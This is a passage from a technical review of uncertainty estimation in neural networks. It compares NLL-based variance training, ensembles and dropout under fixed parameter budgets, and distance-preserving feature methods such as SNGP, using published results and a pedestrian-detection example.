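Stirn and colleagues first tested this on 500 simulated points, all but two of them clustered in the middle of the range. The mean-only network fitted both isolated points. The NLL network missed one of them by a wide margin and predicted a large variance there, after which that point had almost no influence on training. β-NLL at 0.5 reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and the faithful network fitted both points.

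They then used 11 UCI datasets and also tested each change on its own. The table gives the RMSE on held-out data for four of the datasets, with targets scaled to a variance of 1.

| Training method | Concrete | Energy | Naval | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only baseline | 0.265 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Ordinary NLL | 0.315 | 0.193 | 0.533 | 0.657 |
| Rescaled mean gradient only | 0.293 | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.135 |
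| Variance gradient stopped at the trunk only | 0.294 | 0.193 | 0.581 | 0.454 |
| Both changes (faithful) | 0.265 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.023 |

The rows with a single change are the most informative for the capacity argument because they separate two sources of harm. When Stirn and colleagues only rescaled the mean's gradient, hard points regained their normal weight and the variance could affect the mean only through the shared trunk. The error was still higher than the baseline's on all 11 datasets. So training the trunk for the variance does some harm of its own, which is the kind of conflict Sicking and colleagues meant when they mentioned shared weights. When Stirn and colleagues only stopped the variance's gradient from reaching the trunk, the uneven weighting remained, and the error was higher on ten datasets and equal on one.

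The damage through the trunk could come from too little capacity or from conflicting gradients on the shared weights. Testing wider trunks would help separate these explanations. The faithful networks do show that the trunk had enough capacity to predict the mean at full accuracy and to provide features that give a usable variance.

Stirn and colleagues report that their method was best or tied for best in calibration on eight of the 11 datasets, and in log-likelihood on all 11. But these tallies exclude any method that failed the accuracy test on a given dataset, and ordinary NLL usually failed it. On Boston house prices, the faithful network had a log-likelihood of −17.4, worse than the excluded NLL network's −2.04. Overfitting may be one reason, because the variance output learns from errors on the training data. If the mean fits those data too closely, the predicted variances will be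 too small for new data.

Shared training can also make the mean more accurate. In a genetics task, networks predicted from an RNA sequence how effectively it would guide the Cas13 protein to switch off a gene. On one version of the data, the RMSE was 0.279 for the mean-only baseline, 0.272 for β-NLL at β = 0.5 and 0.274 at β = 1. At β = 1 the mean has the same gradient as under squared error, so any difference from the baseline must come through the trunk. The gain is small, and β = 1 did not improve on the baseline in every version of the data. Still, it is a measured example of the synergy that Sicking and colleagues thought possible. Stirn and colleagues acknowledge that their method rules this out, since a faithful network's mean can never be more accurate than its baseline's.

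### Rare examples

The weighting in NLL probably hurts rare, difficult examples most, because the network tends to make large errors on them and few similar examples contribute gradients in the same direction. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Homoscedasticity* for data in which some values are much scarcer than others, such as photographs of faces labelled with age, where very old people are few. Their loss also stops gradients between the mean and the variance, but it goes further than β-NLL by giving extra weight to points with a high predicted variance, especially when their labels are rare.

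For ages with fewer than 20 training images in one dataset, a network trained with squared error was wrong by 13.4 years on average. The new loss reduced this to 10.8 years, and adding a term that organises the network's features reduced it further, to 9.9. The error on common ages rose from 6.74 to 6.98 years. Zhou and colleagues also compared networks that all had the same two outputs, and reported that the added capacity did not explain the gain.

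The main comparison is with squared error, so it does not measure how much NLL itself harms rare examples. The improvement also does not require an uncertainty estimate, since a method that corrects squared error for the imbalance without predicting variance had an error of 9.7 years on the same rare ages. Giving uncertain points extra weight could also backfire where the uncertainty comes from noise in the data, because training would then focus on errors that the network cannot remove.

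### Failures from too much flexibility

Using separate networks for the mean and the variance avoids conflict over shared weights. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that training these networks can still go badly wrong in two opposite ways.

If the mean network can fit even one training point exactly, the error term for that point vanishes, and ½ log σ² falls without limit as the predicted variance shrinks towards zero. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the predicted uncertainty keeps shrinking at a point the network has only memorised. The usual remedy for overfitting is a penalty on large weights, but here even a small penalty on the mean network can cause underfitting. The mean becomes a flat line, and the variance network fits all the structure in the data as noise.

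Wong-Toi and colleagues trained many pairs of networks with different penalties on the mean and the variance, using simulated curves, four UCI datasets and a climate simulation. A small change in the penalties could switch a pair from one kind of failure to the other. A fairly narrow range of settings between the two failures gave a sensible mean and variance. To explain the pattern, they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and analysed the loss with tools from statistical physics. The resulting equations don't include the network architecture, and they produced a similar map of failures. Engineers can therefore search along one diagonal line through the possible settings instead of the whole plane.

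Penalties chosen along that line gave a more accurate mean than β-NLL on five of six datasets, but some of the scores are poor enough to weaken the comparison. On the yacht data, β-NLL had a mean squared error of about 340, although always predicting the average would score about 1 on data scaled this way. Stirn and colleagues trained β-NLL to an RMSE of 0.023 on yacht data scaled the same way, so the β-NLL runs by Wong-Toi and colleagues probably failed to train properly. Their own method scored 1.22 on the housing data, also worse than predicting the average. The climate data give a more believable difference, with a mean squared error of 0.29 against 0.49.

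Later work agrees that both the mean and the variance need a penalty. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves, for idealised functions, that the loss has no lower limit if either penalty is missing. It cites Sluijterman and colleagues (2024), who tested the effect of different penalties in experiments and also concluded that both are necessary. Immer and colleagues (2023) took a Bayesian approach, in which the penalties follow from prior assumptions that the method tunes to the training data.

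These failures count against the capacity argument because they occur when a network has more flexibility than the data can constrain. A larger network is therefore more likely to have them unless engineers also adjust the penalties.

### When the network really is too small

Adding a variance output does not have to reduce a network's accuracy if the network can represent the best mean, because NLL and squared error have the same best mean. The networks in the sine-curve experiment could represent that mean, and the faithful networks matched their baselines at the same size. Training dynamics therefore explain most of the measured loss of accuracy better than a shortage of capacity does.

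The agreement ends when the network is too small to fit every part of the data. Suppose two kinds of scene are equally common. The true value is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and each has a noise variance of 0.01. Suppose also that the network is so small that it has to give the same answer for both kinds of scene, though it can give a separate variance for each.

The best single answer is 0.5 under squared error, but about 0.01 or, by symmetry, 0.99 under NLL. A network that answers 0.01 is almost exactly right about one kind of scene, where it predicts a variance of about 0.01, and almost completely wrong about the other, where it predicts a variance of about 0.99. Its average squared distance from the true values is 0.49, against 0.25 for an answer of 0.5. Longer training would not fix this, because an answer of about 0.01 minimizes the NLL. β-NLL with β = 0.5 would also give an answer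 of 0.5, like squared error. If the network could give a separate answer for each kind of scene, all three losses would lead it to 0 and 1.

The compromise is not obviously better, since an answer of 0.5 is wrong in every scene. The network trained with NLL is right half the time and has a large error bar the rest of the time. That may suit a car that can use its other sensors when the camera is unreliable, but it is much less suitable if the scenes with large error bars are the ones with children.

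## Dropout and ensembles under a fixed size budget

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles estimate uncertainty from how much multiple predictions disagree, so they don't need a separate output for the error bar. Dropout takes these predictions from parts of one network, which reduces the capacity behind each prediction, while an ensemble adds capacity by using several complete networks. An ensemble's advantage might therefore come from its extra parameters, and comparing the methods at the same total number of parameters would test this.

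### From several answers to one uncertainty

For every pass, Monte Carlo dropout uses a new random mask, a list of zeros and ones that determines which units stay on. A deep ensemble needs only one pass through each of its networks. Both methods produce a list of predictions, and the remaining arithmetic is the same.

For a classifier, the final prediction is the average of the class probabilities. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to split the uncertainty of this prediction into two parts. The method uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. With two classes, entropy is 0 bits if one class has a probability of 1, and 1 bit if each has a probability of 0.5.

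total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

aleatoric part = average entropy of the individual predictions

epistemic part = total − aleatoric part

Suppose two networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If both networks had given 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric.

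In regression, each network in an ensemble can predict both a mean and a variance. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. If three networks predict that a pedestrian is 18, 20 and 22 metres away, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 20 metres with a variance of 1 + 2.67 = 3.67.

### Capacity on each pass and in total

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a model's total size from the number of units active on a single pass. Dropout leaves the total size unchanged but reduces the number of active units. At a dropout rate of 0.2, a layer of 100 units has about 80 active on each pass, and about 64% of the weights between two such layers are in use. An ensemble of five networks uses a complete network on each pass, but its total size is five times as large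 as a single network's.

Dropping some units can leave a network's accuracy almost unchanged on clean images but lower it on damaged ones. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier with 10% dropout on CIFAR100, a version of CIFAR10 with 100 classes. Its accuracy was 79.6%, against 79.8% without dropout. On images with added blur, frost and similar damage, it was 42.6%, against 51.4%. The researchers ran the dropout network once per image, so these figures don't measure the value of disagreement between passes.

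The benefit of averaging depends on how similar the predictions are. If N predictions each have variance v, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

Averaging ten predictions reduces the variance only to 0.91v when ρ = 0.9, but to 0.28v when ρ = 0.2. Durasov and colleagues argue that dropout resembles the high-correlation case, because random masks overlap heavily and so produce similar predictions. They also suggest that constantly changing the masks makes the predictions more uniform, since each unit has to work with every possible combination of the others. When predictions are similar for these reasons, their spread will understate the network's uncertainty, however many passes engineers run.

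### One wide network or several thin ones

*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compares single networks with ensembles that have the same total number of parameters. The networks differ only in width. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so one network has about as many parameters as sixteen networks a quarter as wide.

On CIFAR100, one WideResNet-28-10, a common image classifier with 36.8 million parameters, reached 80.60% accuracy. An ensemble of sixteen thinner networks, with about 2.3 million parameters each, reached 82.52%. Chirkova and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each network size, so the result does not depend on settings that happened to suit thin networks. If anything, the tuning favoured the single network, because they chose the ensemble's settings to suit its members individually rather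 than the ensemble as a whole.

Havasi and colleagues found something similar when they replaced one network with an ensemble of four half-width networks, which has about the same number of parameters. Accuracy on CIFAR100 rose from 79.8% to 81.5%, and the ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.017. An ensemble of four full-width networks, with about four times as many parameters, reached 82.7%. Splitting the parameters among four networks therefore gave more than half of the full-width ensemble's gain in accuracy.

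A thin network has less capacity, so its errors tend to have a larger systematic part, or bias, which averaging cannot remove. Averaging removes only part of the variation between networks. The following invented figures for squared error, with a correlation of 0.2 between networks, show how the two effects can balance:

| | One wide network | Four thinner networks | Sixteen very thin networks |
|---|---|---|---|
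| Squared bias | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Variance of each network | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Variance after averaging | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Here four networks are best. Going from four to sixteen still reduces the variance, but the bias grows faster.

With a small enough budget, even splitting one network into two makes predictions worse. Extra width improves small networks quickly but very wide ones barely at all, so halving the budget lowers accuracy much more when the network is small. Chirkova and colleagues tested two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and transformers on German-to-English translation. Splitting helped except at several of the smallest budgets, and it always helped at each network's standard size.

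The best number of networks grew with the budget, and so did the best size for each network. The budget at which splitting began to help depended on the architecture. On CIFAR100, it was much smaller for WideResNet than for VGG, an older and less accurate design. Engineers therefore cannot judge from the parameter count alone whether a network is large enough to split.

For the image classifiers, Chirkova and colleagues also compared the NLL of single networks and ensembles after applying temperature scaling to both. Splitting improved NLL in the same cases in which it improved accuracy, and the best number of networks for NLL was usually the same as for accuracy or slightly higher. Above the threshold, then, splitting improved both accuracy and uncertainty quality, as measured by NLL, without adding parameters. However, running sixteen networks may take longer than running one.

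### Several networks packed into one

Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, build this split into a single network. A convolutional layer normally computes each output channel from all the input channels. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups and removes the connections between groups. If the groups stay separate from the first layer to the last, the network contains several independent members that run in parallel.

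Splitting a network into M members of equal width leaves each member with 1/M² of the original weights, and the whole ensemble with 1/M. Laurent and colleagues compensate by multiplying each member's width by a factor α, so the total becomes α²/M times the original. With four members, α = 2 gives about the same size as the original network, and α = 4 gives a full deep ensemble. They can also split each member's channels into groups, which reduces the number of parameters further.

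The table compares a single network, a packed ensemble and a deep ensemble on CIFAR100 and on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs. Both ensembles have four members. ResNet-50x4 is a much wider version of ResNet-50.

| Dataset and network | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, ResNet-18 | Single | 75.1% | 0.093 | 11.2 |
| | Packed | 76.4% | 0.041 | 8.3 |
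| | Deep ensemble | 78.2% | 0.018 | 44.9 |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-50 | Single | 78.3% | 0.089 | 23.7 |
| | Packed | 81.2% | 0.020 | 15.6 |
| | Deep ensemble | 80.9% | 0.026 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR100, WideResNet-28-10 | Single | 80.3% | 0.156 | 36.6 |
| | Packed | 83.9% | 0.089 | 36.6 |
| | Deep ensemble | 82.5% | 0.229 | 146.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Single | 77.8% | 0.121 | 25.6 |
| | Packed | 77.9% | 0.180 | 59.1 |
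| | Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.233 | 102.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50x4 | Single | 80.2% | 0.022 | 383.6 |
| | Packed | 81.3% | 0.103 | 392.0 |
| | Deep ensemble | 82.1% | 0.053 | 1,534.4 |

With ResNet-50 on CIFAR100, the packed version matched the deep ensemble with about a sixth of its parameters. Its accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher, which is less than the deep ensemble's standard deviation of 0.43 points between runs. With the smaller ResNet-18, the packed version beat the single network but was 1.8 points less accurate than the deep ensemble. Laurent and colleagues think that ResNet-18 has too little capacity to divide for this task.

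The ImageNet results also suggest that the accuracy gain from packing depends on the network's size relative to the difficulty of the task. The packed ResNet-50 was only 0.1 points more accurate than the single one, even though Laurent and colleagues had widened it to more than twice as many parameters. The packed ResNet-50x4 was 1.1 points more accurate than its single counterpart at almost the same size.

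The deep ensemble was less well calibrated than the single network in three of the five comparisons, as measured by ECE. One likely reason is that the top probability of the averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the members' top probabilities, so averaging can lower confidence but not raise it. This improves calibration when the members are overconfident, as many standard image classifiers are, but worsens it when they are underconfident. The WideResNet training on CIFAR100 mixed images together and softened the labels, which tends to lower confidence. This miscalibration does not come from a shortage of capacity, and temperature scaling after averaging might correct much of it.

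### Too many members in one network

Havasi and colleagues go further and let the members share every hidden layer. Their design, MIMO (multi-input multi-output), takes several images at once and has a separate output for each. During training, the images are usually unrelated, and each output has to classify its own. The other images don't help with this, so the network develops a largely separate path for each one. After training, engineers feed the same image into every input and average the outputs. With three members, this adds about 0.03% to the number of parameters.

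To check whether the paths were separate, Havasi and colleagues varied one input at a time and measured how the activity inside the network changed. Almost every unit responded to just one of the inputs. By contrast, when a network had three outputs but only one input, all three outputs used the same features and gave nearly identical predictions.

On CIFAR100, MIMO with three members raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.0% and reduced ECE from 0.086 to 0.022. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, since the MIMO network trained for 250 passes through the data, with each batch repeated four times, while the ordinary network trained for 200 passes without repetition.

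When Havasi and colleagues increased the number of members, each member's own performance slowly declined because they all shared the network's capacity. The members' averaged prediction improved at first and peaked at between two and four members. Accuracy peaked earlier than log-likelihood, so the best number of members was slightly lower for the prediction than for its uncertainty estimate. This is a small but direct example of the trade-off that Sicking and colleagues had in mind.

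Two further results support the view that a shortage of capacity causes the conflict. When Havasi and colleagues increased the penalties on large weights, which restrict what a network can represent, performance fell faster in MIMO networks than in ordinary ones, and faster still with more members. They also found that ResNet-50 could not support even two independent members on ImageNet, whereas a version twice as wide had less difficulty. The conflict faded as the network grew, as expected in a growth test if capacity is short, though less interference between gradients could also explain this.

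To fix this for ResNet-50, they made the members less independent by giving both inputs the same image with a probability of 0.6 during training. The members could then share some features, much as two tasks can share one signal in a narrow layer. Accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. If the two inputs always show the same image, the members become too similar and averaging them no longer helps.

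Laurent and colleagues obtained weaker results with MIMO. With WideResNet on CIFAR10, it reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for the single network. But they used four members and list the probability of repeating an image as 1. If they define this probability as Havasi and colleagues do, all four members received the same image as each other throughout training, and the comparison is weak evidence about MIMO as designed.

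### Between dropout and an ensemble

Masksembles, a method by Durasov and colleagues, covers the range between dropout and an ensemble. It uses a small set of masks fixed before training, whereas dropout keeps drawing new ones. Each training example uses one of these masks at random, and after training the network runs once with each mask.

A scale S controls the overlap. Each mask switches on about one unit in S, so two random masks share about 1/S of their active units. Measured as the units that both masks use divided by the units that at least one of them uses, the overlap is approximately

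1 / (2S − 1)

At S = 1 all the masks are identical, and the method reduces to a single network. At S = 2 the overlap is about one third. As S grows, the masks overlap less, and the method approaches an ensemble whose members share no units. Increasing the number of masks moves the method towards dropout instead, because masks hardly ever repeat when there are very many of them. The equivalent dropout rate is 1 − 1/S, or 0.5 for S = 2.

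How S affects capacity depends on what engineers hold fixed. If they keep the number of active units at 100 and raise S, the layer has to grow. Durasov and colleagues did this on a toy problem with four masks, and as they raised S from 1.1 to 10, the uncertainty away from the training data became more like that of an ensemble. If engineers keep the layer at its original size, raising S leaves fewer units for each member.

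Laurent and colleagues tested the second arrangement with four masks and S = 2, so each pass used roughly half the channels. On ImageNet, accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the single network for ResNet-50 but only 0.4 points below for ResNet-50x4, as a capacity shortage would predict. The CIFAR100 results fit this explanation less well, since Masksembles matched the single network for ResNet-50 but fell 5.9 points behind it for the much larger WideResNet. The WideResNet runs altered the training images more heavily, which may have made the task too hard for the reduced network, and Laurent and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method.

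Durasov and colleagues report that the method performs about as well as deep ensembles, but these results do not support that in general. The method did improve calibration in some cases. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, it reduced the ECE from the single network's 0.035 to 0.009, with the same accuracy of 94.0%.

### Could one larger network do the same?

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single larger network can match an ensemble, including in the quality of its uncertainty estimates. If so, an ensemble is one way to use more parameters and has no special connection with uncertainty.

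Havasi and colleagues make a fairly close comparison on ImageNet. Doubling the width of a ResNet-50 makes it about as large as four of standard width.

| | Four ResNet-50s | One ResNet-50 of double width |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| ECE | 0.031 | 0.072 |
| Accuracy on damaged images | 42.1% | 45.0% |
| ECE on damaged images | 0.051 | 0.150 |

The wide network was more accurate, especially on damaged images, but its confidence was less reliable. Temperature scaling could narrow the gap in ECE on ordinary images, but might help less on damaged ones. Chirkova and colleagues applied temperature scaling to both single networks and ensembles, and the ensembles still had better NLL at standard sizes, which suggests that scaling doesn't remove their whole advantage. But they tested only on ordinary images from the smaller CIFAR datasets.

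Laurent and colleagues found less favourable results for ensembles on ordinary ImageNet images. A single ResNet-50x4 was more accurate than a deep ensemble of four ResNet-50s (80.2% against 79.2%) and far better calibrated (an ECE of 0.022 against 0.233). On ImageNet-R, whose images are unlike the training data, the single network was again slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated (an ECE of 0.172 against 0.018). The larger network needed almost four times as many parameters as the whole ensemble, so it would not have been an option under a fixed budget.

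The objection is therefore strongest when engineers can use a larger network and mainly want accuracy. It is compatible with the fixed-budget results, because Chirkova and colleagues studied how to divide a given number of parameters, not whether adding parameters could replace an ensemble. A single network also has no members whose disagreement could be used to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, though engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty in other ways.

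Huang and colleagues observed that narrow networks fail on rare tasks, which suggests another reason to prefer one wide network in some cases. If sixteen thin networks all miss the same rare pattern, averaging their answers will not recover it, and their agreement may make the mistake look certain. The test sets in these comparisons consist mostly of common cases, and average scores can hide unequal gains between groups. The 1.9-point gain on CIFAR100 therefore does not establish which design is better for a detector that has to recognise unusual pedestrians.

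### Uncertainty values that change with model size

The capacity of an ensemble's members also affects how much uncertainty the ensemble estimates and how it classifies that uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues varied this capacity on an artificial dataset with two input features and four classes. They changed the width of the single hidden layer in small neural networks and the maximum depth of the decision trees in random forests.

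They expected the aleatoric estimate to fall at first, because more flexible members can fit the data better, and thought the epistemic estimate might rise, because the members' predictions can vary more. The aleatoric estimate did fall considerably, especially for the forests, but the epistemic estimate barely moved. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so engineers who looked only at accuracy could have missed the change.

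The noise in the data stayed the same, so the true aleatoric uncertainty cannot have fallen, and the simplest members overstated it. If every member is too simple to separate two classes, they may all give a probability of about 0.5, and the entropy formula counts this shared weakness as noise. This also happened in the earlier example of two kinds of scene, where the small network's predicted variance could far exceed the noise.

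Too little training data can distort the estimate in the same direction. Wimmer and colleagues trained deep ensembles of ten networks on different shares of the CIFAR10 training images and tested them on the same images. When the share rose from 1% to 100%, the aleatoric estimate fell from 0.71 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the epistemic estimate fell from 0.23 to 0.07. Most of the uncertainty that more data removed had therefore been labelled aleatoric, although aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be the kind that more data cannot remove.

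The number of members mattered much less. On the artificial dataset, the estimates were fairly stable for ensembles of 2 to 50 members. The capacity experiment covers only small models on simple data, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in an image network. But it is a reason for caution when engineers make an ensemble's members thinner to fit a budget. If the aleatoric estimate then rises, they may blame a noisy camera and stop collecting data when the members are actually too small.

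## Reading uncertainty from a network's features

Dropout and ensembles need several predictions for each input. Another approach uses less computation by running one network once and comparing the new input's features, here the values in one of the last hidden layers, with those of the training data. If the input's features are far from all the training features, the input is probably unfamiliar. This works only if the network preserves the differences that make an input unfamiliar, and training a classifier does little to preserve differences that don't affect the label.

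### Feature collapse in two dimensions

Suppose two numbers describe each object in front of a car. *a* measures how human its outline looks, and *b* measures how shiny its surface is. In the training data, pedestrians lie near (1, 0) and signposts near (−1, 0), so *b* hardly varies. A network with *a* as its only feature classifies every training example correctly.

Suppose a shop puts an inflatable figure on the pavement, at (1, 4). The figure is 4 units away from a typical pedestrian, twice the distance between pedestrians and signposts, but its feature value is 1, the same as a pedestrian's. The network will therefore be as confident about the figure as about a real person, and no estimator that uses only this feature can distinguish the two.

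*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) describes this problem, called feature collapse, as a network mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same representations as familiar ones. In the example, the network could still lose b even if it had a second unit to represent it, because b doesn't help predict the label and keeping it would not reduce the training loss. A penalty on large weights would even push the network to drop b.

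*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarises earlier work on a related effect called neural collapse. After long training, the features of all images in a class converge on one point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Later theoretical work found that, under mild conditions, this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss.

A network can have neural collapse, which concerns training images, without feature collapse, which concerns unfamiliar ones. If it maps every pedestrian to the same point and the inflatable figure to a different one, the tight cluster makes the figure easier to detect.

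### How SNGP preserves distances

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes how SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) modifies an ordinary network. SNGP constrains the hidden layers so that they preserve distances, and it replaces the output layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

The constraint works on residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Engineers limit the block's weights so that g can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most α, which is less than 1. To do this, they rescale each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The correction can then cancel at most a share α of the difference, so at least 1 − α survives. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial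 Prognostics* (2025) gives the resulting bounds. For two inputs a distance d apart, after k blocks,

(1 − α)^k × d ≤ distance between features ≤ (1 + α)^k × d

With one block and α = 0.5, the inflatable figure would stay at least 2 units away from the typical pedestrian.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (Goldenberg, Schram and colleagues, 2023) used a five-layer residual network with a limit of 0.8. Its version of the formula has an exponent of 4 for five layers, so distances could shrink to 0.0016 times their original size or grow to 10.5 times.

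The bounds also don't cover a layer that reduces the number of dimensions, because such a layer can't pass its input through unchanged. Goldenberg and colleagues replaced that layer with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. Distances between features then matched distances between inputs more closely.

The new output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as inputs move away from its training data. It first converts the features into a vector φ, using cosine waves with fixed random settings. The prediction is a weighted sum of the entries of φ. In the version that Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) implement in *URL*, the uncertainty is

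variance = φᵀ (I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ

where Φ contains the vectors of all training inputs and I is the identity matrix. Suppose that 99 training images have the same φ, of length 1, and that all the others are at right angles to it. A new image with this φ then has a variance of 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. If its φ is at right angles to every training vector, the variance is 1. But if the hidden layers have mapped the inflatable figure onto the pedestrians, its variance is as low as theirs. The new output layer therefore depends on the constraint.

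### Evidence for the constraint, and its limits

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues tested whether such constraints help. They generated artificial targets for the inputs of 13 real datasets so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty. They ranked inputs by each method's epistemic estimate and compared this ranking with the correct one. The correlation was 0.65 for a regression version of SNGP, which was among the best of 17 methods, and 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on unconstrained features.

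Those two methods also have different output layers, so Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalization to eight other neural-network methods. For the four that read epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, the correlation rose by 0.10 to 0.11. A strong penalty on large weights gave at most half of this gain, so restricting the network does not fully explain it. Ensembles and dropout did not improve, because they rely on disagreement between predictions.

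Deeper unconstrained networks preserved distances worst. This is further evidence that a lack of capacity is not the main cause of feature collapse, since adding layers should otherwise have helped.

Another of their experiments illustrates that distance is an incomplete measure of unfamiliarity. They trained models on the chemical properties of white wines and used the epistemic uncertainty estimates to detect red wines. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen red wine gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen white one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

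| Method | All wines | Red and white wines equally far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained to separate red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The last row shows that the matched wines still differed in ways that a model could learn, but SNGP detected almost none of these differences. With images, distances between pixel values are also a poor measure of differences in meaning. A pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes thousands of pixels, while a small reflection may distinguish the inflatable figure from a person. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) avoids this problem in its definitions by assuming a distance that is above zero only for inputs with different meanings, but engineers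 rarely have such a measure.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. The constraint could in principle reduce accuracy because it rules out some functions the network could otherwise compute. But Goldenberg and colleagues reported better predictions from their constrained network than from three other uncertainty methods. Their network also had a new first layer, which may explain the improvement.

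DUQ, another distance-aware method, classifies each input by its distance from learned class centres, and it can fail badly. In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026), its accuracy was 1.6% on 200 species of birds, compared with 47.2% for an ordinary classifier, and 12.9% on dog breeds, compared with 56.4%. DUQ was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images, so the lower accuracy did not bring better uncertainty estimates. It probably failed to train properly on so many similar classes. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes, its accuracy was 88.8%.

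### Do compact classes hide unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers disagree about whether compact class features make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that they do, because neural collapse concentrates the features in a few directions that matter for classification, which makes the network insensitive to simple structural differences. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes a particularly severe loss of feature variety when all training images come from a single domain. A detector trained only on street scenes might have this problem.

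In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested the effect with CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. On CIFAR10, CenterLoss improved classification accuracy, but the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell slightly, from 0.948 to 0.937.

One possible reason is that Ray's detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from a class relative to the class's spread in each direction. If training removes most of that spread, the detector has less information about which variations are normal.

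*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) found the opposite when comparing the layers of an image classifier. Layers with more compact classes were better at detecting unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77) but less useful for learning new classes (−0.60). The layers also differ in depth, so compactness may not be the only cause.

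They therefore used separate features for the two goals. An added loss term keeps the features in the main part of the network spread out. Two layers with fixed weights then make the classes compact, and the network uses the features from these layers for classification and detection. The table compares ordinary networks with this design. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

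| Network | Classification error | Error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary | 12.2% | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG17, separate features | 12.6% | 41.9% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 15.4% | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18, separate features | 16.1% | 47.7% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, ordinary | 31.8% | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, separate features | 32.0% | 52.6% | 83.2% |

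Detection improved in all three networks, and classification error rose by less than one percentage point. However, the detectors accepted most of the unfamiliar images.

Compactness does not explain the whole improvement. In ViT-Tiny, detection improved although the classes became slightly less compact by the main measure. The method also changes the normalisation layers. Without that change, VGG17's error on new classes was 52.0%, so separate features alone did not produce the improvement in that error.

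The two sets of results are compatible if an unfamiliar image's position matters more than the size of the clusters. Compact classes leave more empty space between them, which helps only when the network maps unfamiliar images into that space rather than onto a cluster.

### Estimators on frozen features

Engineers can also add an uncertainty estimator to a trained network without changing the network's weights. The network's answers, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same. (In regression, stopping the variance's gradient at the trunk gives similar protection.) But the estimator, like temperature scaling, cannot recover information that the network has discarded.

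One remedy is to give the estimator more than the last layer's features. Ray's detector also uses features from an earlier layer, which retain more information about texture. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* considers joining the raw input to the features. In the two-dimensional example, this would restore b and put the inflatable figure at least 4 units away from the typical pedestrian, but it would also restore every irrelevant difference, which could be a serious problem for images.

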